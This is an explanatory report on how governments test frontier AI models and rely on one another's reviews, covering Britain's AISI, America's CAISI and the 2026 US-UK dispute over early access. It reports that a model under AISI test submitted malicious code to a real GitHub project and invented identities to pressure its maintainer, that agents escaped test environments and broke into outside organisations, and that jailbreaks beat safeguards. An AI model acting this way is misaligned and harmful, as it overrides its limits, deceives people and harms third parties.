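# How governments share and rely on each other's reviews of frontier AI models

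## What does it mean for one government to rely on another's review of an AI model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Governments review such models because the abilities that make them useful, in programming or biology for example, can also help people who want to break into computer networks or build weapons. In a review, a public body tests the model, reads the developer's documents and judges the risk. Only a few governments can do this before a model reaches the public. The others are exposed to the same models but know less about them. They can build their own testing capacity, go without, or use a foreign body's findings. Deference is the umbrella term for using a foreign body's findings, and it covers several arrangements that differ a good deal in what the relying government gives up.

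### The parts of a review

Anyone can test a released model, but a public body usually needs the developer's permission, known as pre-release access, to test an unreleased one. The results also depend on which version is tested. The public version has safety filters, so testing it shows only what the filters let through, which may be much less than the model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore runs its cyber tests with some filters switched off and with access to the open internet, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Such testing has its own risks, as the incident in the report shows. In July 2026, AISI found that AI agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

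An evaluation is a single test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes four techniques for measuring capability. The one that needs the fewest resources is a set of questions, with answers that software marks against rubrics written by experts. In agent tests, the model receives tools and must complete a multi-step task, often by finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer. In red teaming, specialists interact with the model and try to get harmful help from it. Human uplift studies compare people who work on a task with the model against people who have only existing tools such as internet search. A quick automated round takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, while a full round of expert red teaming can take several weeks. AISI warns against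 making strong claims from automated tests alone.

Every capability score also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, extra training, software tools and computing budget. AISI says it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to the most that a well-motivated attacker might get from a model. Someone who sees only a low score therefore cannot tell whether the model is weak or the testers were rushed.

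In separate safeguard tests, testers attack the model's filters and trained refusals to see how much effort it takes to get around them. Because a highly capable model can be well guarded and a less capable one hardly guarded at all, a government that reads only the capability findings or only the safeguard findings will misjudge the risk.

The reviewer also reads the developer's own evidence, and checking it is a large part of an outside reviewer's job. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) reported that, when Britain founded the institute, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading AI companies and outsiders could not verify the results.

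The last step is to judge whether the risk is acceptable, which no test score can settle. Getting from the score to that judgement takes what AISI calls risk modelling, which means tracing how a measured ability, such as coding, could lead to a particular harm, such as an attack on a power grid. AISI also wants to set capability thresholds in advance, so that certain results would trigger certain responses, but it said it had only begun that work.

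### Institutes and regulators

Most of the public bodies that run such tests trace back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries and the European Union took part in the summit's session on testing, alongside developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The governments agreed that they had a role in seeing that external testing happens, and the UK government announced a shared ambition to pass on the outcomes of evaluations to other countries "where relevant". Britain launched its AI Safety Institute the same day, building on an existing taskforce, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States announced its own institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave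 of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with such a body by the autumn of 2024, and an international network now links many of them.

Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all had technical staff, a mandate centred on the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. The lack of regulatory powers matters most for any foreign government that wants to use their work. These institutes can test, publish, advise and warn, but they cannot order a developer to hand over documents or change a product, or fine one that refuses, as a regulator can. The UK government said at the outset that its institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. The European Union's AI Office does some of the same technical work, but Araujo and colleagues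 described its mandate in 2024 as much broader and stronger, since it also regulates the market.

An institute that can't legally compel developers to share information depends on their goodwill. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that companies may withhold information from an institute that passes it on too freely, unless the law requires them to provide it. A foreign government relying on the institute's review sees only what the developer showed the institute and the institute then felt free to share.

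### Work sharing, reliance and recognition

AI policy has no settled vocabulary for these arrangements, so this section borrows from medicines regulation, where drug regulators have used one another's work for decades and have settled terms for doing so. The clearest official source is the World Health Organization's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021). Medical device regulators still build on it, for example in guidance from their international forum (IMDRF, 2026). The table applies the WHO terms to frontier models, using invented examples in the last column.

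| Term | What the authorities do | Who decides | Example with a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work sharing | Divide, or jointly carry out, the tasks of one review | Each authority for itself | Two institutes test the same unreleased model, one for cyber risks and one for biological risks |
| Reliance | One gives significant weight to the other's review | The relying authority, which answers for the result | A ministry studies a foreign institute's findings before it lets civil servants use the model |
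| Recognition | One accepts the other's decision or certificate as its own | In substance, the authority that reviewed first | A state treats a foreign licence for the model as valid at home |
| Mutual recognition | Each accepts the other's decisions | Whichever authority reviewed first | Two states sign a treaty to accept each other's licences |

WHO treats recognition as a special, more formal kind of reliance, but the distinction matters because responsibility is divided differently under each. WHO says a relying authority "remains independent, responsible and accountable", even when nearly all its evidence comes from abroad. Recognition spares the second authority any further assessment, so it usually requires binding legal provisions and evidence that the first authority's requirements are strict enough to satisfy the second's. Mutual recognition takes even longer, because each side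 must first assess the other's regulatory system and show that the two are equivalent.

WHO says that a regulator must establish "sameness of product" before relying on a foreign assessment, a condition that is awkward to apply to AI. The medicine it is reviewing must be essentially the one the foreign regulator examined, with the same composition, strength and intended use. The regulator must then ask whether the foreign conclusions apply at home, where the climate, the patients or the other medicines in use may differ. Both checks require some expertise, and WHO is explicit that reliance does not remove the need for a capable local authority.

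### Four things a state can defer on

Relying on another government's review can mean accepting its test results, its test methods, its judgement of what risk is acceptable, or its decision to allow or restrict the model. A government can accept some of these and reject others.

A case from April 2026 illustrates the differences. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a test of a model from the American developer Anthropic on a simulated attack against a company network. The attack had 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the model completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts. Suppose the government of a small state reads this. It has a competent cyber-security agency but nobody who tests AI models.

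The state has little reason to dispute the figure of three successes in ten attempts, and it cannot produce a better one. It should still read the figure with care, because so few attempts fit an underlying success rate anywhere from about 7% to about 65% (an exact 95% interval). The result firmly shows that the model can succeed, but it does not establish a 30% success rate. The state also has to ask which model AISI tested. A month later AISI reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, and *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) gives its score on the same simulation as 6 in 10. On so few attempts the two scores alone would not prove an improvement, but the newer version also finished a second simulation that the earlier one had failed to finish. WHO's sameness problem is acute here because a developer can change a model within weeks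 and barely change its name.

A state that accepts the method accepts that this simulation tells it something about its own networks. AISI had directed the model to attack and given it access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside them, but declined to say whether it could do the same to well-defended ones. The test may be realistic for a town hall with old software and no monitoring, but it is much less so for a bank with a security team on duty all night. AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes). Performance was still rising at that limit, and AISI expected it to rise further beyond it, so an attacker with more money might succeed more often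 than 3 times in 10.

The state's agency can do most of this without testing the model itself. If it wants more, it can run a small, targeted test on something the foreign review left out, such as the software its municipalities use. It may not be able to copy AISI's own test in full. Thurnherr proposes that institutes share evaluation standards and software by default, but puts detailed test methods in a "gray area", because a leak could show malicious actors how to draw out the abilities the tests look for.

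The case for deferring to another government is weaker for **the judgement of acceptable risk**. People who had the same findings about Anthropic's Mythos model disagreed about how serious they were. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, while sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and had been released without a catastrophe. Some of that dispute is factual, and evidence from abroad can help to settle it. The rest depends on how much risk a society will bear, and for what benefit. Thurnherr similarly treats the likelihood and consequences of an event as matters for shared evidence, but says that setting the threshold may be a political decision that each jurisdiction rightly keeps for itself.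 *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that like-minded states could agree on safety thresholds together, because thresholds reflect their "risk appetite and values". A small state therefore has reason to check whose thresholds it would be adopting. If its hospitals run on poorly protected networks, it may reasonably reject a risk that Britain would tolerate. If it badly needs the model for its own cyber defence, it may reasonably accept a risk that Britain would reject.

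The small state has no foreign decision to follow, because AISI neither approved Mythos Preview nor forbade it. Anthropic, a company, kept the model from general release. AISI did advise organisations to install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep full logs. The state can adopt that advice immediately, and probably should. But it has to decide for itself whether its ministries may use the model, whether to warn the operators of its power grid, and whether to ask Anthropic for access.

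### Findings without a decision

Few governments formally approve frontier models, so there is often no decision for another government to recognise. A drug regulator that practises recognition accepts another regulator's marketing authorisation, which is a legal act with a date and a responsible authority. AI institutes usually produce findings, and they have been wary of presenting these as anything more. AISI considers the science too young for independent evaluations to work as certification, by which it means a confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

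For now, recognition and mutual recognition mostly describe possible future arrangements. Work sharing and reliance describe what governments can already do, though reliance fits imperfectly because WHO's definition assumes an authority that takes foreign assessments into account "in reaching its own decision". Many states have no authority responsible for decisions about frontier models themselves. They make related decisions, such as what software the state buys, what its cyber agency tells hospitals, and which uses an existing regulator will permit in schools or banks. A foreign finding can inform any of these decisions, as long as someone in the government has the job of reading it.

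A foreign institute's silence about a model is especially easy to misread. Where regulators license products, both the presence and the absence of a licence are informative. But an institute that has published nothing alarming about a model may have tested it and found little, tested an earlier version, found something it could not share, or never had access. Thurnherr places results from before a model's release among the information that institutes should not share by default with the wider network, though they might pass it to a trusted ally. A small state outside that circle will usually learn of a finding only once the model is in use on its territory, when it can no longer influence the release and can only adjust its own defences.

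## Which governments can test frontier models themselves, and what does it take?

Few governments test frontier models before release, so a state that wants to learn about a model that early must become one of them or have close ties to one. Britain and the United States both have institutes that test unreleased models with the developers' agreement. The European Union has legal powers over developers that these institutes lack. Money would help a newcomer, but it would also need things that are hard to buy, such as classified knowledge of weapons and the trust of a handful of companies.

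### What a tester needs

A tester needs access to the unreleased model, preferably to a version that will answer dangerous questions. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, says in its May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers want to see what a model can do without its safeguards because somebody may later get past them or steal the model. Sharing such a version is risky for the developer because it could be stolen or misused, so the developer has reason to deal with few governments and to ask how each will protect the model.

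The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff with experience in companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Testing requires this mix because engineers build the test environments and get the model to perform at its best, while specialists in biology or hacking judge whether an answer would help an attacker.

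Judging some test results requires secret knowledge. When it founded AISI, the UK government argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because these need "access to very sensitive knowledge". An evaluator who wants to find out whether a model has worked out an unpublished step in making a weapon must already know the step. CAISI draws on evaluators from across the American government, who give it feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. A small state with no weapons laboratories could hire good engineers and still have nobody who can judge whether a model's answers about weapons are correct. It is better able to test for cyber threats if it already has a competent cyber-security agency.

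CAISI's agreements also support testing in classified environments. Without such an environment, officials might have to enter classified information into a company's computer to test how the model responds to it. Test facilities also have to contain the model, as AISI's July 2026 incident showed.

Computing costs add up because testers repeat each task many times. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated attack, which together could use up to a billion tokens. AISI says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing capacity in Britain's AI Research Resource and exascale supercomputing programme. That figure covers national facilities, so it doesn't show how much AISI itself spends. A state without such facilities can rent computers, but it may then have to cut tests short.

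### Access by consent

AISI and CAISI cannot compel companies to give them access, so both have negotiated for it. AISI says it has pre-deployment access to leading models and "privileged access" to how companies develop them. It has also signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The British government was still asking for cooperation in late November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

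On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluations before and after release, as well as joint research. NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, a trade-press article, identifies these as the August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two agreements were less than two years old, so the terms can change even for a government that already has access.

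NIST also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total doesn't separate tests before release from tests afterwards, and several evaluations may concern the same model. It also doesn't show how many results a foreign government can read. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story from November 2026, reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its safety reports and that in August Congress began asking why. By the time of the story, CAISI was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or suppress findings,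 while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

A developer that gives access voluntarily can delay, narrow or withdraw it, and other governments can press the developer to do so. In September 2026 the US government asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's testers. By contrast, the EU's AI Act has placed obligations on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

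### Models that anyone can test

A government can test an open-weight model without the developer's consent, because anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The government can run the model on its own machines, without the filters that a company puts around an online service, and can retrain it to weaken its refusals. The developer can't change the downloaded copy, and two governments can check that they have tested the same file, which largely removes the problem of "sameness" described above.

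One drawback is that the tester gets the model on the same day criminals do, when nobody can recall it. The tester also needs enough hardware to run a very large model, which the developer would otherwise supply.

A government can still learn something about closed models it cannot access by testing open ones. The AI Security Institute found that, on cyber tasks, two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A small state can therefore test the best open model to estimate roughly what the best closed models could do in cyber half a year earlier. The estimate may not apply to biology or other fields, and it will miss any new capabilities in the latest closed models. Cyber agencies also have good reason to test open models because attackers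 can use them without any company watching.

### Money, staff and powers compared

AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, says AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025, which probably covers several years. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* promised an additional £120 million but did not say over what period. That would raise AISI's annual funding to £106 million if spread evenly over three years, or nearly triple it if provided in a single year.

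Some money for AISI's research comes from companies whose models it may test. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. Microsoft also contributed, and the project's total funding passed £27 million. These pledges are small next to AISI's public funding and support research rather than product tests, but a government relying on AISI should know about them.

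CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV. That figure understates the cost of American testing because evaluators from other agencies also take part. Despite its small budget, CAISI has agreements with five developers, all American or American-owned. A foreign institute with the same budget could have much less to offer those companies or threaten them with.

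The table covers India and the ten members of the Network, the international group of testing institutes. Where a figure is listed as "Unknown", the government concerned may well have published it.

| Government | Annual budget | Staff | Access agreements | Legal powers | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66m, plus £120m over an unstated period | More than 100 technical staff | Voluntary access to leading models; research memorandum with Google DeepMind | None; AISI is not a regulator | Budget, staff and access: AI Security Institute, undated. Extra funding: HM Treasury, October 2026. Powers: UK government, 2023 |
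| United States | About $10m, a press figure | Unknown | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic | CAISI's predecessor had no regulatory powers in 2024 | Budget: WSOC-TV, November 2026. Agreements: NIST and, for the last two names, MeriTalk, May 2026. Powers: Araujo and colleagues, 2024 |
| European Union | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Obligations on general-purpose models since August 2025 | World Internet Conference, November 2026, citing the European Commission |
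| France | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | EU law applies directly; the national institute's own powers are unknown | World Internet Conference, November 2026 |
| Japan | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A law to promote AI; the institute had no regulatory powers in 2024 | World Internet Conference, November 2026; Araujo and colleagues, 2024 |
| South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | AI Basic Act in force since January 2026; powers to test are unknown | World Internet Conference, November 2026, citing the science ministry |
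| Singapore | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; the government launched an evaluation sandbox in 2023 | World Internet Conference, November 2026, citing the media authority |
| Australia, Canada, Kenya | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| India (outside the Network) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

### A survey of 24 countries

A November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, assesses how well 24 countries have prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the programme behind the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Zeng's two institutions, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference itself. Contributors included the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and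 Tencent, as well as the British Standards Institution.

The survey has six dimensions: institutions and organisation; technical safety and evaluation; verification and compliance; risk monitoring and response; accountability, including for open models and supply chains; and international coordination and capacity building. Researchers divided these into 22 indicators and 130 yes-or-no questions, which they answered from laws, official websites, company documents and other public material up to 31 August 2026. For each indicator, they placed each country in one of five tiers, S, A, B, C or D, from highest to lowest, each with its own conditions. For example, a country reaches the second tier for safety research if it has a national research body or programme, a recent official report on AI risk, and either dedicated funding or an official method for assessing risk. The World Internet Conference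 did not combine the tiers into country scores or rankings.

Countries scored highest on institutions, with 51% of assessments in the top two tiers, compared with 34% for technical safety and evaluation and 27% for accountability, the lowest area. Eleven of the 24 countries reached the top two tiers for safety research, but fewer than 40% did so for red teaming and related testing. The writing group attributes the uneven progress to the need for specialist teams, tools built up over time and sustained investment. Within the institutional category, 16 countries did well on setting standards, but only 7 did well on resources and the capacity to implement policy, which matter for testing.

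The 17-point gap depends partly on what the survey counts and how strict its conditions are. A country can reach the second tier for setting standards by adopting international standards, joining the relevant international committee and having a public work plan. To reach it for deployment controls, which count towards the technical dimension, a country must have actually suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system, and only five countries qualified. Leaving out deployment controls raises the technical share to about 39%, and leaving out standards lowers the institutional share to about 46%. With both left out, the institutional share is still higher, but the gap shrinks to about seven points.

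The survey is less useful for judging whether a government can test a frontier model itself. It counts company reports as evidence of a country's red teaming, so a country with large AI developers can do well even if its officials have never tested a model. None of the technical questions cover whether the government has seen an unreleased model or received a version without safeguards, or whether its evaluators have access to secrets.

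Relying on public documents also favours governments that publish. The survey can find little about a classified test, but it counts an official testing guide even if nobody uses it. The writing group acknowledges that failing to find evidence of an arrangement does not show that none exists. China is one of the 24 countries, so many of the writers were also judging their own country. The survey gives credit for domestic safety benchmarks, and the Beijing institute publishes one, but the survey does not rank countries, which limits what anyone could gain from a generous reading.

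The sample leaves out most of the states that would have to depend on other countries' tests. It includes eight Network members and India, but neither Kenya nor the EU as a body. Only three of the 24 countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) fall into the World Bank's two lowest income groups. The writing group warns against extending its findings to countries it did not assess.

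## How have the United States and Britain shared testing, and what happened when Washington asked to go first?

The United States and Britain have the most developed arrangement for testing frontier models together. It began in 2024, when their institutes jointly tested two unreleased models. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AISI until the American government had tested them. Less than three weeks later, the press reported that the White House had changed its mind.

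### The joint tests of 2024

On 1 April 2024 US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and British technology secretary Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. The two countries' AI safety institutes would develop tests together, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model and look into exchanging staff. The memorandum gave neither institute a right to see companies' models, so both still depended on developers for access.

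That autumn Anthropic gave both institutes access to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in October. The institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development, and also attacked its safeguards. They asked it questions, set it multi-step agent tasks and had specialists probe it, then compared it with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models. In December they published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, covering the same three areas but not safeguards.

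Each institute used its own cyber tests, and the models ranked differently on them. The upgraded Claude solved 32.5% of the American institute's hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model (35%), but 36% of the British institute's "apprentice"-level challenges, more than the best comparison model (29%). OpenAI's o1 beat the best comparison model on the American challenges, by 45% to 35%, and lost on the British ones, by 36% to 46%. A government that read only one institute's figures could have misjudged which model was the better hacker. Both institutes found that publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, usually worked against Claude's safeguards.

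The two institutes shared work, but neither relied on the other's results in place of its own. They coordinated their testing, shared findings with the developers before release and published their results side by side, but both ran cyber and software tests. The overlap took extra effort but let each government check the other's figures. Each institute also needed its own access to the model, and Britain would lose its half of the work if a developer withdrew that access.

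### The June order and the export ban

In early June 2026 the White House published an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, implies a date of 2 June, though other sources differ by a day. The order provides for developers to voluntarily give the US government an exclusive preview of "covered models" before any other "trusted partner" sees them. A classified threshold determines which models are covered.

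RUSI objects to the secrecy of the order's criteria, not to governments seeing models early. It points out that the EU's AI Office can also demand access, but under powers published in the AI Act, whereas nobody outside the American government can see the criteria in the order. The secrecy is also a practical problem for AISI. Unless Washington tells it where the threshold lies, AISI can't know in advance which models the Americans will want to see first, so it can't plan its staff and computing time around them.

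Ten days later, on 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an export-control directive ordering it to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 was a version for general use that Anthropic had launched three days earlier, while Mythos 5 was the more restricted model. Anthropic suspended access for all customers, Americans included, because a ban based on nationality was difficult to comply with. The government cited national security, and RUSI also describes a disagreement over a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit.

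AISI had already tested both models by then. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British minister said that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access before release. The government is answerable for what its ministers tell Parliament, so this is much firmer evidence than most of the later press reports about September. The minister added that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had used what they learned to advise British companies and regulators on their defences.

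Another peer said that AISI had found ways around both models' safeguards before launch, including some that could let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this, and said only that AISI had tested the models. If the peer was right, AISI had found problems similar in kind to the one that led Washington to impose the ban days later, though nobody in the debate said it was the same jailbreak. The peer wanted Parliament to give AISI the power to delay a launch. The minister declined to promise that and said that existing regulators were best placed to handle AI risks in their own sectors.

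Speakers in the debate disagreed about the American action. One peer complained that Anthropic had received less than 90 minutes' notice. Another saw no hidden agenda, since Washington had used the law available to it to address a security flaw, and American companies had lost access too. The minister said only that Britain was in touch with the US government and that American export decisions were not hers to discuss.

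The controls lasted 18 days. The government lifted them on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic could then release Fable 5 widely, but restored Mythos 5 only to a limited group of approved American organisations while it worked with the government on expanding access.

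AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, the month after the ban, even though the public description of who could use the model mentioned only American organisations. The evaluation is known because it went wrong. When the model failed to get protected information out of a simulated network, it submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

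### AISI gets one model and misses another

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report. Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards and went only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Such a model particularly interests a foreign government's cyber specialists because they can learn from it what attackers might soon be able to do.

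In the same period, AISI did get access to OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI had tested it before its public release, so Britain had not lost access to every American developer's models.

The fullest official account of the refusal is a letter from Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) quotes de Zoete as writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He also wrote that AISI talked daily with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and had long-standing arrangements to test models from the major developers. Mint also quotes him as saying that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry.

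De Zoete's letter shows that neither AISI nor other foreign bodies had the model, but in the passages quoted by the press he gives no reason. Members of Parliament were also finding it hard to question him in person. Byrne (2026) wrote to de Zoete on 7 September to complain that the committee had asked in July for a meeting, but AISI had not confirmed the request until that week and had then offered a date during a recess. Byrne wanted the meeting for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and his letter does not mention Mythos 5.1.

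### The request to let Washington go first

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro suggested that AISI would miss those models as well, but neither company confirmed it.

Politico's anonymous sources said that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber policy office. The senior administration official who explained the reasons was also unnamed. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official, again unnamed, confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Politico got no comment from Anthropic, Bloomberg got none from OpenAI, and neither outlet heard back from the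 White House. Still, people in both countries confirmed the request and the official who spoke to Politico defended it, so it is reasonable to accept that the White House made it. Its exact wording and date are less certain, and so is whether the companies felt free to refuse.

Accounts differ on how strong the request was. Politico wrote that the White House "asked". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, says that the administration "told" the companies to withhold their models and calls this a policy that required White House approval. A request has no legal force, but by September both companies had seen the commerce department cut off two of Anthropic's models with a letter. RUSI had already concluded from the June directive that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

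The American official gave two reasons: the developers were American companies, and the government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The policy closely matches the June order, which puts the US government ahead of other trusted partners, though the official did not mention the order in the quoted remarks.

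The claim that this was standing policy is compatible with AISI's pre-release tests of Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The policy as described concerns the order of testing, so AISI could have gone second each time and still finished before release. How much Britain loses by going second depends on how long a developer waits to launch after the American test. If a company launches two days after the Americans finish, AISI will not have had time for even a quick automated round.

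### What explains the Mythos 5.1 decision?

The timing suggests that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI because the White House had asked it to. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states this as fact but names no source for the link. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an article in Russian that appears to draw on the Financial Times, quotes a British government source who said that some officials suspected an American request, but it adds that nobody had confirmed the suspicion. AISI may not have known the reason, since Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave it no explanation.

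According to Stan, Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners. Washington evidently had some say in who received the model. Together with the unnamed official's claim that American review came first for every new model, this makes it plausible that Washington made its request before 1 September. But 24 September is only the date of Politico's report, and later accounts do not date the request.

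The restriction could also have carried over from June. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 came back with approved American organisations getting access first and wider access to be worked out with the government. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 in almost the same terms two months later. If the restriction did carry over, Anthropic would have been applying an existing arrangement to a new version without anyone having to ask. But AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July under the same arrangement, so either it had an exception that did not extend to the new version, or something changed over the summer.

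Anthropic also had more reason than OpenAI to avoid another quarrel with Washington. Harris and Cho recount that in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court, with mixed results. A company in that position might withhold a model from foreigners without being asked. That would help explain why AISI got OpenAI's model but not Anthropic's at about the same time. This is an inference, and Anthropic has not given it as a reason.

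There is fairly strong evidence that the American government influenced who received Mythos 5.1, but no proof that the request reported on 24 September caused Anthropic to refuse AISI.

### The case for going first, and Britain's answer

The American argument has some merit for cyber capabilities. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software is most valuable to defenders who get it before attackers do, and the US government has many systems to protect. Each additional tester also increases the risk of theft, or of an accident like the one in AISI's July evaluation, when Mythos 5 attacked a real project. But none of the American officials quoted in September cited that incident, and Anthropic had admitted that its own agents had escaped from test environments and broken into outside organisations, so American testers would face the same problem.

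Britain replied publicly through an AISI spokesperson, who told ITPro that the risks "do not stop at national borders", that no country can tackle them alone, and that AISI would go on building its own scientific understanding of these systems. National security officials were more worried in private and feared a trend in which AISI would no longer get the newest models, according to the government source quoted by Minval Politika. The same article says that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access, which the Financial Times reported in August. If that is right, the British government was worried before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1.

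Britain's argument is also strongest in cyber, since British hospitals and ministries run much of the same software as American ones and face the same attackers once a model is released. A head start for American defenders does Britain little harm if it lasts a few days and the Americans share what they find, but it does more if AISI learns about a new capability only when criminals do. The two institutes ranked the same models differently in their 2024 results, which suggests that a second tester could also find what the first missed.

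RUSI cautions against overrating early access, because tests before release are a limited guide to what a model will do in real operations. They use stand-ins for harmful tasks, and their results depend on the tools that testers give the model. AISI could still learn a good deal by testing a model after release. But a foreign institute could not wait for the public version of a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to selected American organisations.

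### The reversal

On Sunday 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, and that American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House. Rozen, covering the story for Reuters, received no immediate comment from the president's spokespersons, OpenAI or Anthropic. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said on the record in a speech that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. By saying "retain", he avoided admitting that Britain had lost any access, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

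By these accounts, Britain regained its access through politics. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan, who credited a recent summit with King Charles III where ministers and technology executives had talked. The reports mention no new safeguards at AISI, no change in British law and no technical finding that had satisfied the Americans. They also don't mention a written agreement, which would have clarified what each side had promised.

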